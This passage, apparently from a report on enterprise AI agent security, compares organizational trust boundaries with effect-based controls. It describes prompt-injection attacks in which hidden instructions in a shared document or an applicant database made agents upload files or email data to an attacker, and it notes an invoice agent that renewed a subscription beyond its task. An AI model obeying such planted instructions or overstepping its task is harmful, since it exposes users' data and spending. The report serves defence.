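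Companies get around this by treating the provider as inside the organization for certain purposes, usually under a contract that limits what the provider may do with the data. This is sensible, but the boundary then depends on the contract's terms, which software can't determine from an address.

OpenAI divides agents by who operates them. An enterprise-managed agent runs on infrastructure the enterprise controls, while a platform-managed agent runs on a provider's platform.

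| | Enterprise-managed | Platform-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Who runs the harness and the environment around it? | The company | The provider |
| Who protects the agent's credentials? | The company | The provider, for any it stores or passes on |
| Who processes the prompts? | The model provider | The provider, or a model supplier it uses |
| Who decides what the agent may access and what needs approval? | The company | The company |

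Running the agent in-house gives the company control of the credentials and the environment, but prompts still leave the company. Using a provider's platform moves much of the security work to the provider, but the company still has to decide how much authority to delegate. The company may also be unable to inspect parts of the platform, so OpenAI advises companies to find out what evidence the provider can supply.

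Many deployments run partly on a provider's servers and partly in the company's network. For example, a harness on the provider's servers might send commands through a gateway in the company's network. OpenAI points out that the company remains responsible for the gateway even when a remote agent starts the request. It therefore makes more sense to ask who controls each component than whether the whole agent is inside the organization.

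### What Verizon's 48 percent counts

Third parties were involved in 48 percent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, up from 30 percent a year earlier. This doesn't mean that vendors committed them, since partners are rarely the actors in Verizon's data. The figure combines three kinds of relationship:

- **A vendor supplies software.** The company holds its own data, and the attacker gets in through a flaw in the vendor's product or a back door planted in it. Verizon's example of a back door is the SolarWinds attack.
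- **A vendor hosts data.** The attacker breaks into the vendor's systems or steals the customer's account there, as happened to customers of the data-storage company Snowflake.
- **A vendor has a connection to the company.** The attacker starts at the vendor and uses its connection or credentials to reach the company's data. This is how attackers got into the retailer Target more than a decade ago.

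Flaws in vendors' software are weak evidence about the risk of trusting a partner. A criminal can exploit a bug in a wholesaler's firewall even if the firewall's maker has no access to the wholesaler's systems and the wholesaler shares no data with any outside company.

Verizon doesn't give the exact share of these cases, but its figures allow a rough estimate. Of 20,023 breaches, 31 percent, or about 6,200, began with an exploited flaw, and Verizon puts most of these in the software group. Third parties were involved in about 10,700 breaches. If between half and all of the 6,200 belong in the software group, they make up 29 to 58 percent of the third-party total.

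Figures for individual industries also suggest that software flaws have a large effect on the total.

| Industry | Third party involved | Began with an exploited flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 61% | 38% |
| Education | 40% | 34% |
| Finance and insurance | 34% | 22% |
| Healthcare | 32% | 20% |

The industries come in the same order in both columns, as one would expect if software flaws accounted for a good part of the third-party count, though four industries are too few to prove much. Such flaws probably account for part of the count's growth too, since the share of breaches that began with an exploited flaw rose from 20 to 31 percent over the same year.

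Excluding software flaws leaves roughly 4,500 to 7,600 breaches, or between a fifth and a third of the dataset. Most of these presumably involved a vendor that held a company's data or had access to its systems. This share is much more useful than the 48 percent figure to a company deciding how far to trust its vendors, and it is still high.

Vendors can also be slow to fix their weaknesses. In data that Verizon obtained from third parties' cloud accounts, vendors took almost eight months to resolve half of the problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. A company that counts a vendor as inside its boundary accepts that delay, probably without knowing about it.

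### Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift, the chatbot that Salesloft had acquired, let visitors to a company's website start a conversation. Many companies connected it to Salesforce, a service for keeping records about their customers. The connection used an OAuth token, a credential that let Drift act in Salesforce on the company's behalf without the company's password. Drift held the tokens, so anyone who stole them could do whatever Drift was allowed to do in Salesforce.

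| Who trusted | Whom or what | What the attacker obtained |
|---|---|---|
| Salesloft | Its GitHub account | The contents of several code repositories |
| Drift | Its cloud environment at Amazon | Tokens for customers' connected services |
| Drift's customers | Drift, to act in their Salesforce accounts | Their records at Salesforce |
| Those companies' own customers | Support staff, with keys pasted into requests for help | Possible ways into further systems |

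The attacker had access to the GitHub account from March to June 2025. How the attacker got from there into Drift's cloud environment isn't public. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) suggests that the repositories contained access keys, which is plausible but partly guesswork.

The rest is better documented. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the attacker used the tokens from about 8 to 18 August to export large amounts of data from many companies' Salesforce accounts, then searched it for passwords and keys. The attacker also read email in a very small number of Google accounts connected to Drift. The attacker used valid tokens and did not exploit a flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Salesloft and Salesforce cancelled all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August.

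Cloudflare (2025), an internet services company, published a detailed account of its own losses. The attacker entered the company's Salesforce account on 12 August, spent several days learning how it worked, and on 17 August copied the text of its support cases in just over three minutes. Cloudflare heard about the problem six days later. It found 104 of its customers' access tokens in the stolen text and replaced them all, though it saw no sign of misuse.

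It's hard to say where this theft crossed Cloudflare's boundary. The data was in Cloudflare's account but on Salesforce's systems, and the attacker reached it using a permission Cloudflare had given to Drift. Nothing had to pass through Cloudflare's network, so an egress proxy there would have had no request to block. SpecterOps argues that customers had extended their trust boundary into Salesloft's cloud, and that most probably thought they were just adding an approved app.

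The same attack failed at Okta, which sells identity and login software. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* (2025) reports that someone tried a stolen Drift token on its Salesforce account. Holding a valid token wasn't enough, because Okta let its integrations connect only from approved network addresses and the attempt came from a different one. This supports boundary-based controls, provided that they are specific enough.

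The restriction took considerable work, including sending all employees' traffic through a private network with known addresses. Okta says many software vendors don't offer the feature. Another option is to tie each token to the program that requested it, so a copy won't work elsewhere. Neither method would necessarily stop an attacker who could send requests from inside Drift's own systems.

A similar case followed Drift. Starting in late October 2025, attackers stole tokens from another vendor, Gainsight, and reused them to get into its customers' Salesforce accounts, according to Okta's *First Drift, now Gainsight*.

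### A tool that nobody had bought

Drift's customers had chosen Drift as a supplier, but a 2026 breach involved an AI agent tool that the affected company had never agreed to use. The tool, Context.ai's consumer workspace, let agents write documents and act in the user's other applications. An employee of Vercel, which hosts websites and apps, apparently signed up with a work account and granted the tool "Allow All" permissions. Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026) states that Vercel was not its customer and that Vercel's settings seem to have let the employee grant this access to the company's Google Workspace.

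An attacker then broke into Context.ai's cloud environment and probably stole some of its users' tokens. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into the employee's Vercel account, and moved from there into internal systems. The attacker read settings that customers had stored with Vercel. Customers often keep passwords and access keys in these settings, and Vercel had to tell those affected to replace them.

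Forrester's *Not A Vendor, Still A Breach* calls this a "definition gap", because Context.ai had no contract with Vercel and wasn't on any list of its suppliers. A boundary based on contracts would have excluded the tool, even though it already had access. The list of applications to which employees have granted tokens is a better starting point, since it records which ones can access the company's data. A company could also require an administrator's approval before employees grant broad permissions, which would have been a useful check here even if nobody had heard of Context.ai.

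### Data leaving through an approved address

An egress allowlist can stop a theft even after a person and a model have both been fooled, but it has a similar weakness when many customers share an approved service. Anthropic learned this from a flaw in Claude Cowork, which runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that isolates the code from the rest of the user's system. The allowlist included Anthropic's own address because Cowork can't function without it.

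Someone outside Anthropic reported that an attacker could use this address to steal files. In the attack, a document in the folder that the user had shared with Cowork contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's own Anthropic account. The agent followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to Anthropic with the attacker's key. The proxy allowed the upload because the destination was on the list, so the files ended up in the attacker's account.

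The allowlist worked as designed, but when Anthropic approved its own address so that Cowork could call the model, it also approved uploads to other customers' accounts, which were reachable at the same address. Anthropic concluded that an allowlist entry is better understood as a grant of capability, covering every function that anyone can reach at that address.

Anthropic fixed this by checking whose credential each request carries. A second proxy, inside the virtual machine, intercepts traffic to Anthropic and passes only requests with the token issued to that session, so it rejects the attacker's key even though it is valid. The check has to happen on the user's side because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish a Cowork request from one sent by any other customer's program.

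This seems like a good solution to Anthropic's problem, but it would be harder for the wholesaler to copy. Anthropic knows its own service and issues the tokens. The wholesaler would need a comparable check for its storage provider, its code host and any other shared service on its list, and for some of those services it may be hard to tell one customer's requests from another's. The fix also doesn't settle what an agent may do with the right credential.

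The functions available at an approved address can change as well. OpenAI advises companies to treat every tool connection as a grant of capability, and warns that a connector that can only read today may gain the ability to write after an update. It recommends blocking new functions until someone responsible has reviewed them. Anthropic distinguishes tools installed locally, which a company can inspect and keep at one version, from hosted tools, whose behaviour can change at any time after approval. An entry that the wholesaler approved in January could therefore allow more in June, even if nobody at the company had edited it.

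### What a usable boundary has to specify

A domain name or company name alone is too vague to define an agent's boundary. A usable entry also has to specify the account, the functions, the data and how long the permission lasts. An entry that only names a cloud provider, for example, would not limit the wholesaler's agent to storing delivery documents there.

| Part of the entry | What the wholesaler might write | What it guards against |
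|---|---|---|
| Account | Our account only, using the credential issued to this agent | Uploads to another customer's account, as with Cowork |
| Function | Read and upload files, but don't create public links | Broad grants, like the one at Vercel |
| Data | Delivery notes and packing lists | Exposure of unrelated secrets, like the keys in Cloudflare's support cases |
| Time | Until 31 March, or until the provider adds a function | Forgotten permissions and tools that change after approval |

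The same entry can handle most cases where membership is unclear. It might give the contract technician access to one server until the job ends, or let a guest read shipment times but not prices. The company wouldn't need to decide whether either person is an insider.

Such entries would have limited the Drift theft more than prevented it. Drift needed some access to its customers' Salesforce accounts, and an expiry date doesn't help much when a token is in daily use. But a website chatbot probably doesn't need to export years of support cases. With a narrower grant, the attacker might have been able to create new cases or read a few recent ones, but not read the whole archive.

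Most of the administrative work is keeping the entries accurate. If the wholesaler's agents use 40 outside services and someone spends half an hour on each one every quarter, the reviews take 80 hours a year. That is manageable, but it excludes the technical work, which can be much greater. After the Drift breach, Cloudflare disconnected every outside service from its Salesforce account, reconnected them one at a time under stricter controls, and began replacing their credentials every week.

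Slow updates to the list also hold up employees' work. If the logistics firm moves its tracking site to a new address on a Monday and the wholesaler takes until Friday to approve it, the agent can't update deliveries until then. Someone will be tempted to approve the provider's whole domain, or to paste the shipping data into a personal AI account.

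## What should be measured instead of the boundary, and what would it cost?

An allowlist entry that names an account, a set of functions, a type of data and an end date already describes what an agent can do, as well as where it can send things. A company could go further and decide which actions need approval by estimating the possible harm more directly. Several measures track harm more closely than the organizational boundary does, but they all need information that an email address doesn't provide, and collecting it costs money and introduces new errors.

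### Reach, blast radius and maximum completed effect

OpenAI's guide for enterprises uses three measures. An agent's blast radius is the harm still possible despite enforced controls. Its reach is the data and systems it can access, the actions it can take and where it can send things. Its "maximum completed effect" is the most consequential result it can produce before someone or something else has to make an independent decision.

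The guide's example is an agent that summarizes customer cases and drafts replies. Its reach is broad because it can read sensitive records and prepare a message to an outsider. If a person has to approve each reply, the agent can't send one on its own, but by then it has read the records and may have another permitted way to disclose them. OpenAI therefore advises limiting what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

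Maximum completed effect is probably the most useful of the three for deciding where an approval belongs. The wholesaler's stock agent could get to the production database in three steps, although it had no permission to touch it. If a person reviews every website release, the most the agent can complete along that path is a request for a release. Without the review, it could destroy the database. A boundary-based control can't distinguish these two arrangements, because the agent's own actions are internal in both.

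The estimate's accuracy is limited by how well the company knows its own systems. When Clinton's team at Anthropic wrote down a worst case for its incident-response agent, it overlooked a second agent that could write code.

### Authority limited to the task

When the invoice agent tried to renew a lapsing subscription, the payment may have been within its reach and spending limits, so those limits don't explain what went wrong. OpenAI's remedy is to limit an agent's authority to its task, so that the agent can pay routine invoices but needs a fresh decision to renew a subscription.

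The organizational boundary can't separate paying an invoice from renewing a contract, because both can send money to the same outside company. A rule that held all outside payments would catch the renewal but also stop every ordinary invoice, while a list of approved vendors would let the renewal through.

One way to enforce the limit is with a token that records who requested the work, why, and what the agent may do. The agent's software exchanges the token for short-lived credentials, each valid for one resource and one kind of action. A token for processing approved invoices would never yield a credential for signing contracts, even if the agent had a good reason to want one.

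This works best for repetitive jobs, where someone can write down in advance what the job includes. It is much harder for a request like "sort out the late delivery". In one automatic approach, a model picks the tools a task needs at the start, and the rest are removed. *The Same Zero* (2026) tested this on the banking tasks in AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants prompt injections in simulated office and consumer applications. No attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 25.0 percent of its tasks, compared with 86.6 percent without the filter. Only 4.3 percent of attacks succeeded against the undefended agent, so the filter removed a fairly small risk but also most of the agent's usefulness. A person who knows the job would probably choose the tools better, but would have to do it for every kind of job.

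### Reversibility

OpenAI also advises companies to ask which outcomes are irreversible, costly or regulated, and which would be hard to detect afterwards. Detection matters because people can only undo a change they have noticed. A useful measure of reversibility therefore compares how long the company has to undo an action with how long someone will probably take to notice it.

At the wholesaler, staff would notice a deleted production database (f) within minutes, and if the hosting company delays permanent deletion for 48 hours, they can easily reverse it. A false change to a supplier's bank details (e) takes seconds to correct, but perhaps nobody notices until the supplier complains a month after the due date. By then the criminal has moved the money. Under these conditions the deletion does less harm, even though it looks far more dramatic.

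Reversibility has a practical advantage over the boundary because a company can make an action easier to reverse. Adding a delay or a separate backup makes the same action safer, whereas a company can't make an external email internal. Neither safeguard helps much once a secret has been disclosed.

### Labels that travel with the data

Another measure is the origin of the content that prompted an action. Two systems from 2025, CaMeL from Google DeepMind and FIDES from Microsoft, use information-flow control to let software enforce rules based on origin. Each piece of data carries labels for where it came from and who may read it, and anything the agent makes from that data inherits the labels.

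CaMeL builds on a two-model design that Willison proposed in 2023. The privileged model receives the user's request and plans the work, while the quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains a flaw that Google DeepMind's researchers found in this design. If the quarantined model has to find Bob's address in a document, instructions hidden in the document can make it return the attacker's address, and the system will then send the file meant for Bob to the attacker.

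In CaMeL, the privileged model writes a short program before any model reads the untrusted text. Willison's example is a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and remind him about a meeting. The program has three steps:

1. Fetch the last email.
2. Have the quarantined model extract Bob's address from it.
3. Send the reminder to that address.

Instructions hidden in the email can't add a fourth step, because the program is already complete, but they can still corrupt the address. The software that runs the program therefore tracks where each value came from, and treats the address as untrusted because it came from the email. Before sending, it checks that the recipient is trusted. A known address passes, and the system can ask the user about an unknown one.

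CaMeL checks its rules at each tool call, which makes some rules hard to express. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security agent that must resolve or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. The paper's extension of CaMeL checks the whole program before it runs. At the wholesaler, if a plan released code (g) without a review step, the extension could reject it before the agent did any work. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies the program to check every route through it.

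*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which lets the agent plan as it goes. Its labels combine by simple rules. If Ana, Ben and Chen may read one file, and Ben, Chen and Dee may read another, only Ben and Chen may read a summary of both. Origin labels take the more cautious value, so a summary of a trusted file and an untrusted email is untrusted.

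Before a tool call, FIDES can apply two rules. One allows a consequential action only if untrusted content didn't influence it. The other allows data to be sent to a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is permitted to read the data. For the payroll file and the wiki (d), FIDES would compare the few payroll clerks listed on the file's label with everyone who can open the wiki, and block the post. It would allow the same file to go to an outside accountant who was on the list. This check treats colleagues and strangers alike, but it depends only on who receives the data. Contextual integrity also takes into account the terms on which the data was shared.

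An agent that strictly followed the first rule would soon be useless, because reading one stranger's email would taint everything it did afterwards. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text under a name, such as "email 1", and showing the planning model only the name. The agent can forward "email 1" without reading it. If it needs to know whether the email asks for a meeting, an isolated model can read the text and return only yes or no. An attacker could still force the wrong answer, but it's hard to fit an instruction into one word.

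### What the two systems scored

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, now a very old model. In their tests, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent with no defence. Against FIDES, 21 succeeded with its rules switched off and none with them on, after the researchers set aside three cases they considered misjudged. A basic agent under similar rules also had no real failures. The security therefore came from the rules, and hiding untrusted text mainly let the agent do more work under them.

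In the reported tests, FIDES completed an average of 50 percent of tasks across the four kinds of application. A basic agent that was also under security rules completed 42 percent, and an unrestricted one completed 84 percent. A company that switched from the unrestricted basic agent to FIDES would have lost about two-fifths of the completed tasks. With a stronger model, o1, FIDES's lead over the restricted basic agent grew from about 8 percentage points to 16.

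Later tests of CaMeL show a similar tradeoff. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks, and *SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version on the full benchmark.

| Test | Successful attacks with rules on | Tasks completed with rules on | Tasks completed in a less restricted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES, GPT-4o, all applications | 0 | 50% | 84%, ordinary agent |
| CaMeL, GPT-5.2, banking | 0 of 231 | 37.5% | 66.7%, CaMeL with rules off |
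| Adapted CaMeL, all applications | 0 of 629 | 29.9% | 60.8%, SecureClaw's own system |

Even with its rules turned off, CaMeL on GPT-5.2 let through only one of 240 attacks in the banking test. In about two-thirds of the task-attack pairs, the attacker needed a step that the agent's program would never include. This suggests that most of the protection came from fixing the plan in advance. But the attacks were standard ones, and an attacker who knew that the rules were off would target the data instead of the plan, as in the example of Bob's address.

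An agent can also score zero by doing nothing. *MetaPermit* (2026) inspected runs of CaMeL with another model, MiniMax-M2.7, and found that the program usually retrieved the information but stopped before finishing the user's task. The benchmark counts such a run as a blocked attack, so a company should measure how often the agent both completes the task and resists the attack in the same run.

More precise rules recover some of the lost work. A rule might let untrusted text appear in the body of a message but not determine its recipient. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (2026) reports that agents with checks of this kind on each part of a tool call completed 8 to 16 percentage points more tasks than CaMeL on three models, at the same level of security. They still completed only 38 to 46 percent of tasks.

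*The LLMbda Calculus* describes a more successful agent, Randori, which tests its program on made-up data before running it for real. Its program can also "endorse" an untrusted value, or deliberately mark it as trusted. This is fairly safe if the value must be one of a few fixed categories, and riskier if it can be anything. Randori completed 75 percent of the banking tasks with GPT-5.2, twice the rate of CaMeL with rules on, although the test has only 16 different tasks and the margins of error are wide. Across three models, two of 1,296 attacks on Randori succeeded.

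Both failures involved the same task. The user asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, but the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Labels can't solve this, because the user had told the agent to trust whatever the file contained. Blocking every payment based on a file would stop the attack, but also the legitimate task. The wholesaler's phone call to the supplier would work better, because it checks whether the account number is correct.

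### Labels lost between agents

Labels protect a chain of agents only if each handover preserves them. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) gave each of three agents its own copy of CaMeL and asked the system to send a summary of job applicants to Julie on Slack. An attacker had hidden an instruction in the applicant database to email the data to an outside address.

The agent that read the database and the agent coordinating the job both treated the hidden instruction as untrusted. But the coordinator then included the summary in its written request to a third agent, which handled notifications. That agent treated the whole request as its user's instructions, so it added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". The boundary here is between agents, and the mistake is much like trusting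 a colleague's message because of who sent it.

The fix sends the instruction and the data separately, so the receiving agent's planning model never reads the data. On a benchmark with five models, attacks succeeded 12.9 percent of the time without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with separate copies of CaMeL, and 0.0 percent with the fix. Separate copies therefore stopped almost all attacks except those aimed at the handover. Agents completed fewer tasks with the fix, but the drop was modest for the strongest models.

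### Scoring the eight actions

Five of the wholesaler's eight actions (b, d, e, f and g) are harmful. The boundary rule requires approval for every external action. The effect rule requires approval for any action that would show data to someone who shouldn't see it, change where money goes, destroy data the company needs, or put unreviewed code into use.

The effect rule depends on someone labelling the sensitive files, so the table also shows what happens if nobody has labelled the customer list or the payroll file. The combined rule keeps the effect rule and also makes anything containing company data wait before it goes outside, unless someone has marked it as public. The brochure is marked as public, and opening an ordinary web page sends no company data, so the added condition delays neither.

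| Action | Harmful? | Boundary rule | Effect rule | Effect rule, labels missing | Combined rule, labels missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Brochure to a customer | No | Hold | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (b) Customer list to a stranger | Yes | Hold | Hold | Allow | Hold |
| (c) Lunch menu in the chat | No | Allow | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| (d) Payroll file on the wiki | Yes | Allow | Hold | Allow | Allow |
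| (e) New supplier bank details | Yes | Allow | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| (f) Deleted production database | Yes | Allow | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| (g) Unreviewed code released | Yes | Allow | Hold | Hold | Hold |
| (h) Public web page opened | No | Hold | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| **Harmful actions caught** | | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| **Harmless actions stopped** | | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

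With complete labels, the combined rule gives the same results as the effect rule. The effect rule's perfect score means little, because it is easy to write a rule that fits eight actions already sorted into harmful and harmless. The constructed example shows how each rule errs but not how often. Most of its actions are harmful, while nearly everything a real office agent does is routine.

Small changes to the actions would also produce errors that the table doesn't show. The effect rule would hold a genuine change of bank details as well as a false one. If it classes opening a page as harmless reading, it might also allow a harmful version of (h), in which an attacker has the agent open a web address with the customer list encoded in it and the site's owner reads the list from the server's log. The combined rule would catch this only if the software inspected the whole address, so it may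 be safer to limit the agent to approved sites once it has read anything sensitive.

The boundary is still useful when nobody has labelled a file's sensitivity. The combined rule holds an unlabelled file if it is leaving the company and allows it if it is staying. This stops the customer list from leaving but lets the payroll file move around inside. The company could hold unlabelled files everywhere, but then even the lunch menu would be held until someone labelled it.

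Software can detect three of the five harmful actions without sensitivity labels: changing a bank account field, deleting a database, and releasing code without a recorded approval. These checks are nearly as mechanical as reading an email domain, so a company can measure some effects directly without using a model to judge anyone's intentions.

### What approvals cost

Under all these rules, a person must decide whether to allow the actions that are held. Anthropic found that users approved about 93 percent of Claude Code's permission requests and paid less attention to each request as the number grew. The approval rate alone doesn't prove that users were careless, since most of the requests were presumably fine. The test in which people refused only 13.6 percent of clearly dangerous commands is better evidence that approval is a weak safeguard.

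Experienced users let Claude Code proceed automatically about twice as often as new users, but they also interrupted it more often. They seem to have stopped checking each step and started watching for signs of trouble. That may be a sensible way to supervise one agent, but Anthropic doubts that it will work as well when agents write more complicated commands or several work at once.

The best way to save reviewers' attention is to make approval unnecessary, and fewer requests can also mean better decisions. In the invented month of 10,000 actions, the boundary rule produced 1,015 requests, 15 of them harmful. If a sandbox removed 84 percent of the requests, as Claude Code's did, and all of those were harmless, the reviewer would see about 162, and one in 11 would be harmful instead of one in 68. The 84 percent figure comes from coding, so the reduction might be smaller for an office agent.

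Anthropic describes sandboxes as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. The virtual machine that contains Claude Cowork also kept out the security software that companies use to monitor their computers. Administrators can export logs afterwards, but they can't watch the agent live as they could with that software.

### What least privilege costs

Least privilege means giving each account only the access it needs, and task-limited authority applies the same idea to a single job. Few people object to this in principle, but companies are slow to do it. In Verizon's data, vendors took almost eight months to resolve half of their problems with weak passwords and excessive permissions. The full remediation rate across the 354 cases in the sample was 31 percent.

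The same companies were faster to fix problems with multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. They resolved half of them in about a month, probably because everyone knows the correct setting. Someone who finds an account with 200 permissions has to work out which ones it needs, and removing the wrong one may break something. Verizon considers it almost impossible to make these decisions well under normal time pressure. Its figures mix passwords with permissions and aren't specific to agents, so they can't be used to predict how long the wholesaler would take. But an agent's needs change with every task, which should make the decisions harder.

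A company could start by removing permissions that an agent never uses, according to its logs. This takes little effort and is unlikely to interrupt much work. It doesn't help with powerful permissions that the agent uses every day, such as the office agent's access to payment records. For those, the company needs to limit what the agent can do with them.

### What judgments and lost work cost

Rules about effect also depend on judgments that can be wrong, as auto mode's misses showed. Dykstra warns that attackers can target these judgments by manipulating how a system interprets its users' intentions or the evidence it relies on. For example, an attacker might add a line to the customer list claiming that the marketing department had approved it for publication. This could mislead a model that judges how sensitive the file is, but it wouldn't affect a program that only checks the destination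 against a list of destinations, because that program doesn't read the file.

Labels are harder to manipulate if they come from the system that holds the data. In FIDES, software attaches them as a tool reads each item. Costa and colleagues suggest, for example, that an email's permitted readers could be its sender and recipients. The wholesaler could likewise label everything from the payroll system without anyone classifying individual files. But a copy of the payroll file on an open shared drive might get the drive's label, and the software would then treat every employee as a permitted reader.

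Somebody also has to write the rules and keep them up to date. Willison notes that CaMeL's designers acknowledge this, along with the risk that users will tire of approving exceptions. Running costs also rise. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) found that CaMeL needed 2.82 times as much input text and 2.73 times as much output text as an undefended agent on the median task. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports an overhead of 1.88 times for a design based on CaMeL and 29.6 times for one based on FIDES, which resent the whole history to the planning model at every step.

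Unfinished work may cost more than any of this. In Microsoft's test, FIDES left about 34 more tasks per hundred unfinished than an unrestricted agent did. If an employee has to finish each one at a cost of $5, the protection costs about $1.70 per task. It is worth using if it prevents more than that in expected losses per task, which it might for an agent that reads strangers' emails and pays bills but would not for one that only books meeting rooms. Newer models would probably leave fewer tasks unfinished, so a company should measure how many more tasks the protection leaves unfinished in its own work.

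Employees may also bypass a control that gets in their way. OpenAI warns that friction can push people towards less governed tools, and many employees already have an easy alternative in the personal AI accounts they use on company devices.

### Where to keep the boundary

The boundary works well as a hard limit when an agent needs only a few destinations. The wholesaler's release agent might need only the code host and the website. A short list of approved accounts would then block the theft of a password even if every label were wrong and the model had been fooled. OpenAI distinguishes enforced controls like this list from advisory checks, such as a second model that reviews an action, and argues that advisory checks should never be the only protection against something that must not happen automatically.

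The office agent has to write to customers and suppliers, so the boundary is more useful as one input among several. The company can let public material go out freely, hold unlabelled material, and stop the agent from sending passwords to anyone. It can also require approval before the agent changes a system that belongs to someone else, even if the change would be easy to undo, because the owner hasn't agreed to the risk.

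The company needs to check the action itself before an agent changes payment details, grants access, deletes data, releases code, passes work to a more powerful agent, or handles confidential information about colleagues or competing clients. In these cases, an internal destination is weak evidence of safety and shouldn't be the only basis for allowing the action.

The wholesaler can build this in stages, starting with the three mechanical checks on bank details, deletions and releases. These need no labels and cover three of the four harmful actions that the boundary rule missed. Next it could list approved destinations for agents with narrow jobs, then label data from the payroll and customer systems. Full information-flow control can wait until the company has an agent that must read strangers' messages and take consequential actions in the same session. Few office tasks need both, and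 it may be cheaper to split the reading and the acting between two agents and have a person approve what passes between them.
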